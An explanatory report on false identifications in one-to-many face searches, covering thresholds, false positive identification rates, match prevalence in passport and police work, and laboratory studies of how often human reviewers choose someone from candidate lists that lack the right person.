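# False identifications in face searches when the person is not in the database

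## What should a reviewer do when the person is not in the database?

A face search compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of photographs of known people and returns the most similar faces. Police forces run such searches on stills from security cameras. Passport and licensing offices run them on new applications to catch people who apply a second time under another name. Specialists call this one-to-many identification, as opposed to the one-to-one check in which a phone or a border gate compares a face with a single stored photograph. In most police work, a human reviewer then decides whether any of the returned faces belongs to the person sought.

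If the database has no photograph of the person, the reviewer should reject every face on the screen, however good the resemblance, and report that the search found nobody. This is difficult because reviewers do not know whether the person is in the database, and the search can produce a list of the same length and layout either way.

In nearly all real uses of face search, some of the people searched for have a photograph on file and some do not. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021), an evaluation of commercial algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these uses "open-set". For example, a licensing office sees first-time applicants, and police arrest people they have never arrested before. One of the few exceptions is a cruise ship, which has a photograph of every passenger, so each search on board should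 find exactly one person.

### One search, step by step

The unknown person's photograph is the probe, and the database is the gallery. The software finds the face in the probe and turns it into a template, a string of numbers that represents the features of the face. It has already done the same for every photograph in the gallery. It then compares the probe's template with each gallery template and gives each pair a similarity score, which is higher when the templates are more alike. Finally, it ranks the gallery by score, and the faces at the top make up the candidate list.

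Scores have no common scale. Only some products use thresholds between 0 and 1, although POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology briefings, describes thresholds that way. In a demonstration with photographs of John Lennon, *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) lists a score of 0.4118 from one recent algorithm as a strong match and 2,521 from an older one as a failed match. A reviewer cannot read a score as the probability that two photographs show the same person.

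GAO's *FBI Face Recognition Technology*, a 2016 audit by the office that audits federal agencies for the US Congress, describes one review procedure. A state or local officer sends the FBI a probe, such as a frame from a cash machine's camera, and asks for between 2 and 50 faces; the default is 20. The system compares the probe with every searchable photograph, without human involvement, and returns a ranked list. Staff at the requesting agency must then examine all the faces, and may treat any face they pick only as an investigative lead, not as a positive identification. The database held about 30 million photographs at the time, most of them criminal mugshots. By July 2023 the FBI counted more than 65 million searchable criminal photographs.

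NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) describes three conclusions a reviewer can reach after comparing a candidate with the probe: the two photographs show the same person, they show different people, or they are too poor to support a decision. The software cannot rule people out for the reviewer, because a bad photograph of the right person produces a low score, just as a photograph of a different person does.

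### Full lists and empty lists

The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL, 2025) explains that the operator of a search system chooses the maximum number of faces to return and a threshold, which is the lowest score a face can have and still be returned. Grother's slides give an example in which the eight best scores run from 3.142 and 2.998 down to 0.016. With a threshold of zero and a maximum of eight faces, the reviewer receives all eight, including the one that scored 0.016. Raising the threshold to 3.0 leaves only the top face, and would leave none if the best score were 2.9.

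Investigators normally set the threshold to zero, since they run few searches and have time to review long lists. The FBI system that GAO examined always returned the requested number of faces, even if none was a close match. If the person is not in the gallery, the reviewer therefore gets 20 or 50 faces ranked by resemblance, and even the top one is the wrong person.

The standard measure here is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), which concerns only searches for people who are not in the gallery:

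FPIR = (such searches that return at least one candidate at or above the threshold) ÷ (all such searches)

If a system searches for 1,000 people who are not in the gallery and 24 of those searches return somebody, the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is 2.4%. NIST points out that the FPIR is 100% for a system that returns a fixed number of faces, because every search returns somebody.

That figure was behind a dispute between the FBI and its auditors at GAO. The FBI had set a 20% requirement for false positives, but later decided it was not relevant to a list of 50 leads and never tested it. GAO objected that a detection rate without a false positive rate gives an incomplete view of accuracy. The FBI was right in the narrow sense that no test is needed to show that a search designed to always return a full list will do so. But if the software never rejects anyone, the reviewers have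 to do all the rejecting, so their error rate is the one that matters.

A threshold shifts some of that work back to the software. It has to be very strict to do so, because every person in the gallery is another chance for a stranger to resemble the probe. If a search consists of N independent comparisons, and each has a probability p of wrongly scoring above the threshold, then

FPIR = 1 − (1 − p)^N

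which is close to N × p when the result is small. Grother and colleagues work this through for a gallery of 12 million people. To hold the FPIR to one search in 400, the chance of a false match in any single comparison must be about 1 in 5 billion.

The number of reviewers available often determines where the threshold is set. Grother and colleagues imagine a passport office that receives 10,000 applications a day and has enough staff to review 10 cases an hour. Working around the clock, the staff could review 240 cases a day, so the office might aim for an FPIR of 0.024. Police have other priorities, such as getting leads. When British police chiefs raised the threshold of a face search system to reduce bias in its results, the share of searches that produced potential matches fell from 56% to 14%, according to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition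 technology*. The change was reversed the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. Those percentages don't show how many of the lost lists of potential matches included the right person.

### Absent from the gallery, or only from the list

A candidate list can lack the right person because the gallery holds no photograph of them, or because the software ranked their photograph too low or scored it below the threshold. NIST measures the second kind of failure separately, as the false negative identification rate, which is the share of searches for people in the gallery that do not return them within the permitted ranks and above the threshold. The rate also includes cases where the software crashes or fails to find a face in the photograph.

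GAO found that in the FBI's tests, a list of 50 candidates included the right person in 86% of searches for people in the database. In the other 14%, the reviewer would have had 50 wrong faces even though the person was on file. The FBI had not tested shorter lists, but its officials expected them to do worse. Officials in Michigan said they always asked for 50 because, with a poor probe, the right face is more likely to rank below the top 10 or 20. Newer algorithms do far better with good portraits, but a strict threshold can still exclude a person whom the software ranked first. In the 2021 evaluation, when Grother and colleagues allowed only one false positive in 1,000 searches, the two most accurate algorithms failed to return between 3% and 5% of the people in the gallery.

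A reviewer should choose nobody from a target-absent list, whether the person is missing from the gallery or only from the list. The two cases look the same on the screen, so the search supports reporting that none of the listed faces match, but not that the person is not in the database. A longer list, a lower threshold or a better probe may still bring out somebody who is in the gallery, but if the person is not there, more candidates only give the reviewer more wrong faces to consider. NIST remarks that reviewers may then examine the whole list fruitlessly.

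### The possible outcomes

Once the reviewer has the list, the result depends on who is on it and on whom the reviewer chooses.

| Reviewer's decision | Target-present list | Target-absent list |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the person in the probe | Hit | Not possible |
| Chooses somebody else | False identification | False identification |
| Chooses nobody | Miss | Correct rejection |

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, use separate names for the two entries in the middle row. They call a wrong choice from a target-present list a misidentification and a wrong choice from a target-absent list a false alarm. The distinction makes no difference to the person wrongly chosen, but it matters for reducing the errors, because a reviewer with a target-present list could have found the right face by looking harder, while a reviewer with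 a target-absent list can be right only by rejecting every face. NIST uses "miss" when the software fails to return somebody, whereas in the table a miss means that the reviewer failed to pick the right face from the list.

### Sensitivity and criterion

A reviewer may make few false identifications because they are good at telling faces apart or because they rarely say "match". Psychologists separate these explanations using two quantities from signal detection theory, which are easiest to understand with single pairs of faces. The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer calls a match, and the false alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that they call a match.

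The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Sensitivity (d') is the distance between the two positions, and the criterion (c) shows which way the reviewer leans:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

Suppose a reviewer has a hit rate of 84% and a false alarm rate of 16%. Then d' = 1 − (−1) = 2 and c = −[1 + (−1)]/2 = 0, which means the reviewer leans toward neither answer. After a supervisor warns about false identifications, the reviewer starts to demand closer resemblance before saying "match". The false alarm rate drops to 7%, but the hit rate also drops, to 69%. The z values are now about 0.5 for hits and −1.5 for false alarms, so c has risen to 0.5 while d' is still 2. The supervisor may be pleased with the fall in false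 alarms, but the reviewer is no better at telling faces apart and now misses more true matches.

An error rate that looks small for one pair of faces can become large over a list of candidates. If this more cautious reviewer judged 20 wrong candidates one at a time, each with an independent 7% chance of a false alarm, the chance of accepting at least one would be 1 − 0.93^20, or about 77%. Real judgements are not independent, since people compare the candidates with one another, so this calculation only illustrates the risk.

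### Which answer is the rare one

Match prevalence is the share of lists, or of face pairs, that contain a true match. It falls when people are missing from the gallery, or when they are in the gallery but the software fails to list them. If half of the people police search for are in the gallery, and the software lists 86% of those, then 43% of the lists contain the right person.

A threshold raises the prevalence of true matches among the lists that reviewers see, because nobody has to review an empty list. Suppose that 10 of the passport office's 10,000 daily applicants already hold a passport under another name, and that the software finds all 10. With an FPIR of 0.024, about 240 other applicants also produce lists, which contain only wrong faces. About one in 25 of the lists reviewed therefore contains a true match, compared with one in 1,000 of all searches.

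Matches are rare in many face searches. White and colleagues note that true matches very rarely appear on candidate lists in many forensic and security settings, and the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner reports that about 98% of Police Scotland's searches produce no potential match. At a passport desk, by contrast, the officer compares a traveller with the photograph in the traveller's own passport. Nearly everyone carries a genuine document, so almost every pair matches and impostors are rare. The chance of a match may also be high in some face searches, such as when police suspect an insider of a theft from a hotel room.

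The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to overlook whichever kind of item seldom appears. If this holds for faces, it should lead passport officers, who rarely see impostors, to let them through, and search reviewers, who rarely see true matches, to miss them. The search reviewers would therefore become more cautious about making identifications. Separately, when true matches are rare, a larger share of all identifications is false as a matter of arithmetic, even if the reviewer's d' and c never change. The claim that people pick someone from a list on which every face is wrong is different again, because they could do that at any prevalence.

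## How often is the person missing from the list?

Agencies that run face searches publish counts of searches, leads and alerts. They hardly ever publish match prevalence, because calculating it requires knowing who was really in each probe. The counts still give a rough idea of prevalence, which differs greatly between passport offices, police investigations and live cameras.

### Passport applications

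White and colleagues explained why passport officers so rarely see a true match by citing an estimate that 1 application in 400 is fraudulent. The estimate came from BBC News' *10,000 passports go to fraudsters* (2007), which reported a minister's statement to the UK Parliament, recorded in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2007). Between October 2005 and September 2006, specialist teams at the UK passport service examined a sample of several thousand applications and believed 0.25% of them to be fraudulent. At that rate, there would be 16,500 fraudulent applications for a year's 6.6 million passports. The ordinary checks had stopped almost half of the frauds in the sample.

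Several thousand applications is a small sample for something so rare. If the teams examined 4,000, they found ten frauds, and chance could easily have made it six or fifteen. But the passport service had found a similar rate in the summer of 2002, when it examined some 10,000 applications and put fraud at about 0.18%, or 1 in 550 (Hansard, 2003).

Both figures cover all kinds of passport fraud, but a face search can expose only an applicant whose photograph is already in the gallery under another name. Dhiren Barot, later jailed for plotting terrorist attacks, had seven passports in his true identity and two in false ones, so a search might have caught him. If someone who had never held a passport applied with a stolen birth certificate, the search would return only wrong faces, and the fraud would go through even if the reviewer correctly rejected them all. The minister said that the main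 threat came from first-time adult applications, which could include both kinds of fraudster. The share of searches with a true match in the gallery is therefore probably below 1 in 400, but how far below is unknown.

The estimate also comes from a different country than the officers White and colleagues tested. According to the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report*, the Australian Passport Office compares every applicant, including those renewing, with its whole gallery to look for a second identity. That gallery held about 34.5 million images in November 2025 (Australian Passport Office, *International Fraud Awareness Week*, 2025). The officers in the study checked an average of 60 lists a day. At a rate of 1 in 400, each would see a true match about once every seven working days.

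Newer official figures are counts of confirmed cases rather than estimated rates. A minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2022) lists 268 UK applications confirmed as fraudulent before issue in 2021/22, and 780 passports found that year to have been fraudulently obtained, some of them issued years earlier. Parallel Parliament's *Passports* (2025) puts the number of UK passports issued in 2024 at about 7.7 million. The years don't match, but the figures suggest roughly one confirmed case per 7,400 passports. Ireland's rate looks lower. Its passport authorities referred 128 suspected frauds to the police in the two years to June 2025, according to Laois Nationalist's *128 cases of passport fraud referred to gardaí over past two years*. IrishCentral reports about a million applications a year, which makes roughly one referral per 16,000 applications.

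None of this shows that fraud has fallen since 2006. Confirmed counts leave out undetected fraud, and they depend heavily on definitions. In an answer on Parallel Parliament, a UK minister reported 9,033 detected cases for 2013–14, while the count for the following year, in a new format, was 800. The two audits are old, but they remain the better guide to the amount of fraud because the teams looked for it in a sample of applications.

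### Police searches

Police in England and Wales ran 252,798 searches on stills and other saved images in 2024, according to POST. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month on the UK's national system, against some 19 million custody photographs. *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software, gives a newer figure of 291,341 searches in connection with a November 2026 inspection.

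Counts of matches are harder to compare. Liberty Investigates obtained the UK figures from police chiefs' documents. The New York Police Department (NYPD) and the Detroit Police Department published their own figures, Detroit's in its *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025). Biometric Update reported the Scottish rate in *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*.

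| Searches | Share with a match or lead | What the agency counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK forces, lower threshold | 56% | Searches with potential matches | Liberty Investigates |
| UK forces, higher threshold | 14% | Searches with potential matches | Liberty Investigates |
| New York, 2019 | 25% (2,510 of 9,850) | "Possible matches" per request | NYPD |
| Detroit, 2025 to 21 December | 11% (1 of 9) | Investigative leads | Detroit Police Department |
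| Police Scotland | About 2% | Matches | Biometric Update |

These percentages do not measure match prevalence. The UK share fell by three quarters when police chiefs raised the threshold, and the proportion of culprits with a custody photograph cannot have changed that much in a month. Police Scotland searches the same national database but reports about 2%. Perhaps the Scottish figure counts only the matches that survived human review, while the 56% counts every search in which the software returned a candidate. Differences in photograph quality may also explain part of the gap.

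Detroit's nine searches are too few to establish a rate, since one lead in nine is statistically compatible with a long-run rate from under 1% to nearly 50%. The Detroit Police Department (2025) also changed how it labeled results, from "no match" and "possible match" in October 2025 to whether the search developed an investigative lead by December. These categories can differ, because a detective may receive a plausible candidate and then rule that person out. The department ran 136 searches in 2021 and 100 in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*, before a legal settlement over misidentification brought in stricter rules. The few cases that still qualify may differ from the earlier ones in how often the culprit is on file.

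According to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025), the New York council member Tiffany Cabán complained at a hearing in February 2025 that the police had not updated the statistics on their website since 2019. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) puts the NYPD's searches at about 26,000, but that total doesn't show how many of the people searched for were in the gallery. The FBI's 86% detection rate doesn't show this either, because it covers only people known to be on file.

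A search result does not prove whether the person was in the database. The person may be there even if the search produces no lead, and a lead may be a stranger whom the reviewer chose by mistake. In one New York case, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants in the city, found that a detective uploaded a possible match hours after the NYPD's main face search unit had reported "no match". A unit in the intelligence division had been producing matches where the main unit found none, and the lawyers questioned where its photographs came from. That unit may have searched a database that included the right person, or it may have picked the wrong face.

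### Live cameras

Live systems compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a gallery of people the police are looking for, and alert nearby officers when a score exceeds the threshold. These systems scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, according to POST. London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which 2,067 were true, and a false positive rate of 0.0003%. If that rate is the ten false alerts divided by all the faces scanned, the force scanned about 3.3 million, and roughly one in 1,600 produced a true alert.

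Matches are thus a tiny share of the faces scanned but 99.5% of the alerts that reach an officer. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* (Davis, Dray and colleagues, 2021) had described live camera operators as having to disregard many false alarms to find a rare true match. The London officers were in the opposite position, because nearly all their alerts were correct.

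Fewer than half of the 2,067 true alerts (962) led to an arrest, even though the identifications were correct. The counts also leave out people on the watchlist who walked past without setting off an alert. The rate depends on whom the police put on the list and where they park the van. Cambridgeshire Police scanned 56,000 faces during their first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*). London's rate would give about 35 true alerts, but there is no particular reason to expect the same rate in Peterborough.

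### Who is in the gallery

In a police search, match prevalence cannot exceed gallery coverage, the share of the people sought who have a photograph in the gallery. Better software or a sharper probe cannot raise that limit. An arrest database will not contain a culprit who was never arrested, such as a burglar on a first offence, or one whose only arrests were abroad.

The size of a gallery is a poor guide to its coverage. The UK's 19 million custody images show fewer than 19 million people, since somebody arrested five times may have five photographs. The share of culprits on file matters more than the share of the population, and may be much higher. People with many arrests probably commit more than their share of burglaries, so coverage could be good for burglary but poor for crimes that people tend to commit once.

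Police have also kept custody photographs of people who were never charged or were later cleared, according to Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors found forces still holding custody images they should have deleted. Keeping these images adds to coverage only if the people in them later appear in probes, and until then each image is another wrong face that a search can return.

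Scotland's biometrics commissioner and police inspectorate judged a sizeable portion of the custody images collected between 2019 and 2024 to be unusable for face recognition, Biometric Update reports. Police Scotland searched 3,813 probes against the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner. Some of the unsuccessful searches may have been for people whom Scottish police had already photographed, but not well enough for face recognition.

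Police can raise coverage by searching other galleries, which may include a culprit with no arrest record. UK forces have run searches on the passport database, which according to POST includes images of over 45 million people, most of whom have presumably never been in custody. In New York, the Legal Aid Society found that the fire department had identified a protest suspect for the police using driving licence photographs and Clearview AI, a service that searches pictures gathered from the internet.

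Prevalence also depends on which cases police choose to search. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* reports that the inspectorate for England and Wales has recommended that forces run a search before closing any investigation. That would add more cases in which detectives had run out of leads. If the culprits in those cases are less often known to the police, prevalence would fall even if the gallery stayed the same.

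### How an agency could estimate it

An agency could try to work backwards from the share of searches that return somebody. Call that share R. Let P be the share of searches for people who are in the gallery, h the share of those searches that return at least one candidate, and f the FPIR. Then

R = P × h + (1 − P) × f

and therefore

P = (R − f) ÷ (h − f)

According to the Home Office, the UK system returned the true match in over 99% of test searches when the person was in the gallery. With h at 0.99 and R at 0.56, an FPIR of 10% would mean that 52% of the people sought were in the gallery, while an FPIR of 50% would mean that 12% were. The same count of potential matches fits both, so the estimate is only as accurate as the agency's knowledge of its own error rates. Test results may be a poor substitute for those rates, because the UK inspectors found officers uploading blurred probes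 and images that contained several faces.

Auditing solved cases would be more direct. The auditor would collect old searches from cases that police later solved through independent evidence such as DNA, and check whether each culprit had a photograph in the gallery on the day of the search. The date matters because the arrest for the crime itself adds the culprit's photograph to the gallery. The auditor would also look for the culprit on the saved candidate list. If 90 of 200 culprits were in the gallery and 72 were on the lists, coverage would be 45% and match prevalence 36%. Both percentages would probably be too high for unsolved cases, because police more easily catch people whose fingerprints and DNA they already hold, and those people also tend to have custody photographs.

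Passport offices can also plant test cases and see how many the staff catch. The UK passport service had begun submitting dummy fraudulent applications by 2003, but the minister declined to publish detailed results, saying that this would harm the service's business interests. White and colleagues similarly suggested inserting known matches into the candidate lists that officers review in face searches. If staff caught, for example, one planted fraud in five, the 1,973 real frauds that the UK service detected in 2002–03 would imply a total of nearly 10,000, close to the 9,000 a year suggested by its audit. This method works only if the planted frauds are as hard to spot as the real ones, but the people who design them have to rely on frauds that have already been caught.

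## How often do people choose someone from a list without the person?

Police and passport records cannot be used to measure how often reviewers choose someone from a target-absent list, because nobody knows who is in most of the probe images. Psychologists instead build their own lists, leave the right person out of some, and count how often people choose someone anyway. Even with good photographs, untrained people typically choose someone from a quarter to a half of these target-absent lists. On lists from real face search software, ordinary passport officers did no better than untrained people, but a small group of specialists did better.

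### One face against ten

*Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 1999) describes the standard experiment. Participants saw a still from a high-quality video above ten studio photographs. The man in the still was among the ten in half of the arrays, and participants had to pick him out or say he was absent.

The researchers made the task easy in most other ways. All the pictures showed young, clean-shaven white men, and both pictures of each man were taken on the same day, so nobody had aged or changed his hair. Participants could take as long as they liked. But the wrong faces did resemble the man in the still, because the researchers chose the ones that other people had rated as looking most like him.

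Megreya (2005) reports in *Processing Unfamiliar Faces* that when the man participants were looking for was not in the array, they still chose somebody about 30% of the time, even though they knew that half of the arrays did not include him. When he was there, they found him about 70% of the time, said he was absent about 20% of the time and chose somebody else about 10% of the time.

With equal numbers of the two kinds of list, those rates mean that three quarters of the false identifications came from target-absent lists. When the right face is on the list, reviewers usually pick it instead of someone else's. When it is missing, a lookalike can be the best match available.

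Doubt about whether the man was there cannot explain all the errors. In a second experiment, Bruce and colleagues included him in every array, and participants still made many mistakes. Letting people replay short video clips of him as often as they liked helped only slightly.

Other researchers have since repeated the test. Megreya used the same arrays in several experiments at the University of Glasgow, and the table below includes three in which 30 students did the ordinary version. Megreya and Burton (2008), in *Matching Faces to Photographs*, built new arrays from photographs of young men in a graduating class in Egypt and tested 100 students. Half saw a still of the target above the ten photographs, and half saw him in person, standing beside the screen. Fysh, Stacchi and Ramon (2020), in *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition*, tested 146 students,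 friends and relatives in Switzerland, using British police photographs and stills in which the target's head was partly turned.

| Experiment | Chose the right person (target-present) | Chose a wrong person (target-present) | Chose somebody (target-absent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce and colleagues, first experiment | About 70% | About 10% | About 30% |
| Megreya, first experiment | 88% | 4% | 23% |
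| Megreya, fourth experiment | 83% | 6% | 28% |
| Megreya, sixth experiment | 73% | 13% | 36% |
| Megreya and Burton, stills | 71% | 15% | 38% |
| Megreya and Burton, live targets | 73% | 17% | 38% |
| Fysh and colleagues | 69% | Not reported | 53% |

Megreya and Burton say their participants chose someone from about 35% of the arrays that didn't include the target, but the average they report, 6.8 choices from 18 arrays, is 38%. Participants knew that the target would be present on only half of the trials, yet in the version with stills they chose someone from 62% of all the arrays. Seeing the man in person made no difference, so poor reproduction of his face in the still was probably not the main difficulty.

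The three Glasgow figures range from 23% to 36%, although the arrays were the same. Chance could account for most of that spread, because people vary so much on this task that an average from 30 people has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points. The mean of the three figures is 29%, almost exactly what Bruce and colleagues found.

The 53% in Switzerland is harder to explain by chance. Bruce and colleagues had already shown that turning the target's head makes matching harder, but that alone should also have reduced the share of right choices, which was about the same as in their study. The Swiss participants were probably also more willing to choose. Fysh and colleagues suggest that the other five tests in the session had got participants into the habit of choosing, since several of these never called for a "nobody" answer. The order of the tests was random, so comparing the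 people who took this one first with everyone else would be a good way to check this explanation.

### What people do when the comparison gets harder

When faces were harder to compare, Megreya's participants tended to choose somebody rather than reject every face. In the sixth experiment, they also judged arrays in which every face was upside down, which makes faces much harder to tell apart. The share of target-absent arrays from which they chose somebody rose from 36% to 56%. On target-present arrays, wrong choices rose from 13% to 30%, while misses rose only from 14% to 19%.

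A short memory test in Egypt, however, produced fewer false identifications. Megreya and Burton showed 92 other students each target for 30 seconds, then showed them the ten photographs five seconds after removing him from view. These students chose someone from only about 20% of the target-absent arrays, compared with 38% when the target stayed in view. They also missed the right man twice as often (28% against 13% for stills). They apparently made fewer false identifications, despite having less information, because they were less willing to choose anyone.

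Students in the Glasgow memory test were not this cautious. After a five-second look and a five-second gap, they chose somebody from 32% of the target-absent arrays, which is within the range found when the target stayed in view. It isn't clear why the two groups differed. The Egyptian students had six times as long to study each face, but that alone would not explain why they made fewer false identifications than people who could look at the target throughout.

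These results suggest that there is no single human error rate for target-absent lists. The rate depends on how well people can tell faces apart and how willing they are to choose someone. That willingness can change with the instructions, the other tests in a session and perhaps the atmosphere during testing.

Megreya and Burton also tested students with only one candidate. When the still and the photograph showed different men, students wrongly said "same" on 16% of trials. If they judged each of ten candidates independently with that error rate, they would choose somebody from 82% of target-absent lists. They actually chose somebody from 38%, so an error rate for pairs of faces is a poor guide to how often people will choose someone from a list.

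### Large differences between people

People vary widely in how often they choose someone from a target-absent array. Among the Egyptian students who saw live targets, individuals made false identifications on between 5% and 72% of these arrays. In Switzerland, at least one participant chose someone from all 40 target-absent arrays, and at least one other did so only once. Half of the Swiss study's participants chose someone from more than 57% of the arrays.

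People who are good at finding the right person do not seem to be better at rejecting the wrong ones. In his first experiment, Megreya gave the 30 students a set of other visual tests. Students who were quick to match line drawings made fewer false identifications on target-absent arrays (a correlation of −0.60), but they were not reliably better at finding the right man. Those who were quick to spot the letter A in lists of words found the right man more often (0.60), but they were not reliably better at rejecting arrays. A third test, finding the exact copy of a drawing among near copies, predicted both abilities. Dozens of correlations from only 30 students are a weak basis for picking staff. But the two abilities were also unrelated for unfamiliar faces in Megreya's later experiments, so an agency that tests reviewers only on target-present lists could easily hire people who make many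 false identifications when the target is absent.

Students who were more confident in their answers found the right man more often, but their confidence was almost uncorrelated with how many false identifications they made on target-absent arrays (−0.09).

### Lists from real passport searches

In the experiments with ten faces, researchers picked the non-matching faces from fairly small collections of photographs, whereas the software in a real search picks them from an entire gallery. White and colleagues published the first test of how people perform on lists that software made this way.

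The probes were photographs from real Australian passport applications, used with the applicants' consent. Commercial software (Cognitec's DBScan), which the passport office also used in its fraud checks, compared each probe with more than a million passport photographs and returned the eight most similar people. Half of the lists contained only these eight strangers. In the other half, the researchers replaced the lowest-scoring stranger with a photograph from the applicant's previous application. They then shuffled the faces so that the order would not reveal the match, and did not tell participants what share of the lists contained one.

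The first experiment involved 36 students, who judged 300 lists each without a time limit. They were right on 45.1% of lists for adults in their forties, 41.1% for teenagers and young adults, and 39.0% for children aged 6 to 13. The previous photographs were almost ten years old on average for the adults in their forties, but only about six years old for the two younger groups. A child's face changes a great deal in six years, so the right photograph was harder to recognise. The age of the person pictured made much less difference on target-absent lists, which did not include the right photograph.

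Half of the lists were target-absent, so a student who rejected every list without looking would have scored 50%, and the actual students scored lower. Rejecting every list would catch no fraud, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's usefulness, but the comparison does show how many of the students' choices were wrong.

### Passport officers and specialists

The second experiment compared three groups on new lists of the same kind. The 24 facial reviewers were passport officers who checked candidate lists as one of many steps in processing an application. They had worked at the passport office for an average of eight years. The seven facial examiners were specialists who studied suspected frauds that the reviewers had flagged, and some of them gave evidence in court. The third group was 48 students and members of the public without training. Everyone judged 180 lists and had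 18 seconds for each.

| Group | People | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained people | 48 | 47.6% |
| Facial reviewers | 24 | 48.1% |
| Facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The reviewers used this software in their daily work but did no better than people who had never seen it. Reviewers with more years in the job also did no better than newer colleagues. One likely reason is that reviewers seldom learn whether their decisions were right. If an officer rejects the photograph of a real fraudster as a match, the fraudster gets the passport and nobody tells the officer.

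White and colleagues describe the error rates on target-absent and target-present lists as comparable. Overall accuracy was about 48%, so untrained people and reviewers must have chosen someone from roughly half of the target-absent lists. Examiners did so 25 percentage points less often, or from between a quarter and a third of the lists. Even these specialists made false identifications about as often as untrained people did on Bruce and colleagues' arrays.

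White and colleagues attribute the difficulty of their target-absent lists to the software, which could search a huge gallery for lookalikes. They reject the age of the photographs as an explanation because ageing affected accuracy only when the right person was on the list. But the possibility of ageing may still make target-absent lists harder. A passport officer who knows that the right photograph could be ten years old has to excuse differences that would rule out a candidate if both pictures came from the same day. The officer has to make that allowance on every list, including those without the right person.

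An unplanned comparison fits the explanation based on gallery size. Participants were more accurate with applicants whom independent judges had classed as non-Caucasian (52.3%) than with Caucasian applicants (48.1%), mainly because they made fewer false identifications. Earlier studies had usually found that people make more errors with faces of another ethnicity. About three quarters of Australian passport holders are Caucasian, so the software had far more people to choose from when looking for a close match to a Caucasian applicant. White and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and their result may not apply to galleries with a different ethnic make-up.

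### Why the examiners made fewer wrong choices but missed as many matches

On target-present lists, examiners found the right person 18 percentage points more often than the other groups and chose a wrong person 20 points less often. Since the three outcomes add up to 100%, their miss rate (how often they chose no one) was almost the same as the other groups', about 2 points higher.

The examiners were better at telling the faces apart. Extra caution cannot explain this pattern, because it would also have raised their miss rate. Their criterion (0.06) did not differ significantly from that of the reviewers (−0.03) or the untrained people (−0.09).

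White and colleagues suggest that the examiners were particularly skilled at detecting differences between faces. Suppose an examiner notices that the candidate who looks most like the applicant has differently shaped ears. On a target-absent list, ruling out that candidate may leave nobody worth choosing. On a target-present list, it may lead the examiner to choose the right face instead of making a false identification. But this skill is little help when the applicant has changed so much that the old photograph looks like somebody else. The examiner then sees real differences and rejects the right person, as an untrained reviewer might.

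This account is plausible, but it rests on results from only seven examiners. Their average of 69.1% is compatible with a true average for such examiners of anywhere from about 53% to 85%. On target-absent lists, their advantage over the larger untrained group was statistically significant by the usual standard, but their advantage over the reviewers fell just short. With so few examiners, the test could also have failed to detect a modest difference in misses.

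The experiment does not show what made the examiners better. The passport office had no formal selection test at the time, but people who are good at comparing faces may be more likely to stay in the job. Examiners also had more training and discussed cases with each other. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%, so job title would be an unreliable way to tell which of two people is better at the task.

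White and colleagues concluded that halving the software's benchmark score gives an estimate of the accuracy of the whole system, software and reviewer together. The rule is convenient but rough. The benchmark measures how often the software lists people who are in the gallery, and the matching figure for reviewers is their hit rate, but White and colleagues based the half on reviewers' accuracy across lists with and without the person. The rule cannot estimate false identifications of people who are not in the gallery, because the benchmark does not include them.

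### A simulated police search

Passport photographs are much better than most police probes. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, used surveillance images from two real criminal investigations. They told 149 American adults, recruited online, that a face recognition program had found three possible matches for each perpetrator. In fact, the researchers had found the candidates with reverse image searches, and neither list included the perpetrator. Participants could choose one of the three faces or answer "none of them".

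On one list, 110 of 149 people (74%) chose somebody, and on the other, 84 of 148 (57%) did. The researchers presumed that everyone chosen was innocent.

These rates are higher than in most of the experiments with eight or ten candidates, even though the faces were not especially similar. In a pilot test, other participants had given the chosen candidates average similarity ratings between 2.7 and 3.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

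The two percentages are still weak estimates of how often people choose someone from a police list. Each comes from a single list, and three different faces could have produced a very different result. To test for bias, Stewart and Kukucka randomly assigned a confidence score or some biographical information to each face, and they didn't test the lists without it. The participants also may not have been paying much attention. When asked at the end which of six statements about the candidates were true, only 21 made fewer than two mistakes.

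### From the laboratory to the passport office

All the participants in these experiments had to choose a face or say that the person was absent. A reviewer at work can also report that the photographs are too poor to support a decision, so some of the false identifications in the experiments may have been guesses by people who would have preferred to give that answer. In White and colleagues' second experiment, participants also had to respond once their 18 seconds were up, but an officer who suspects fraud would presumably look for longer.

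The target-absent lists in that study were more realistic than the target-present ones. Each target-absent list contained the eight strangers whom the software ranked highest. For the target-present lists, the researchers added the true matches by hand, including any that the software would have failed to list. The software would probably have missed the match in only a minority of cases, since it put the right person in its top eight about 90% of the time in a NIST test on 1.6 million police photographs.

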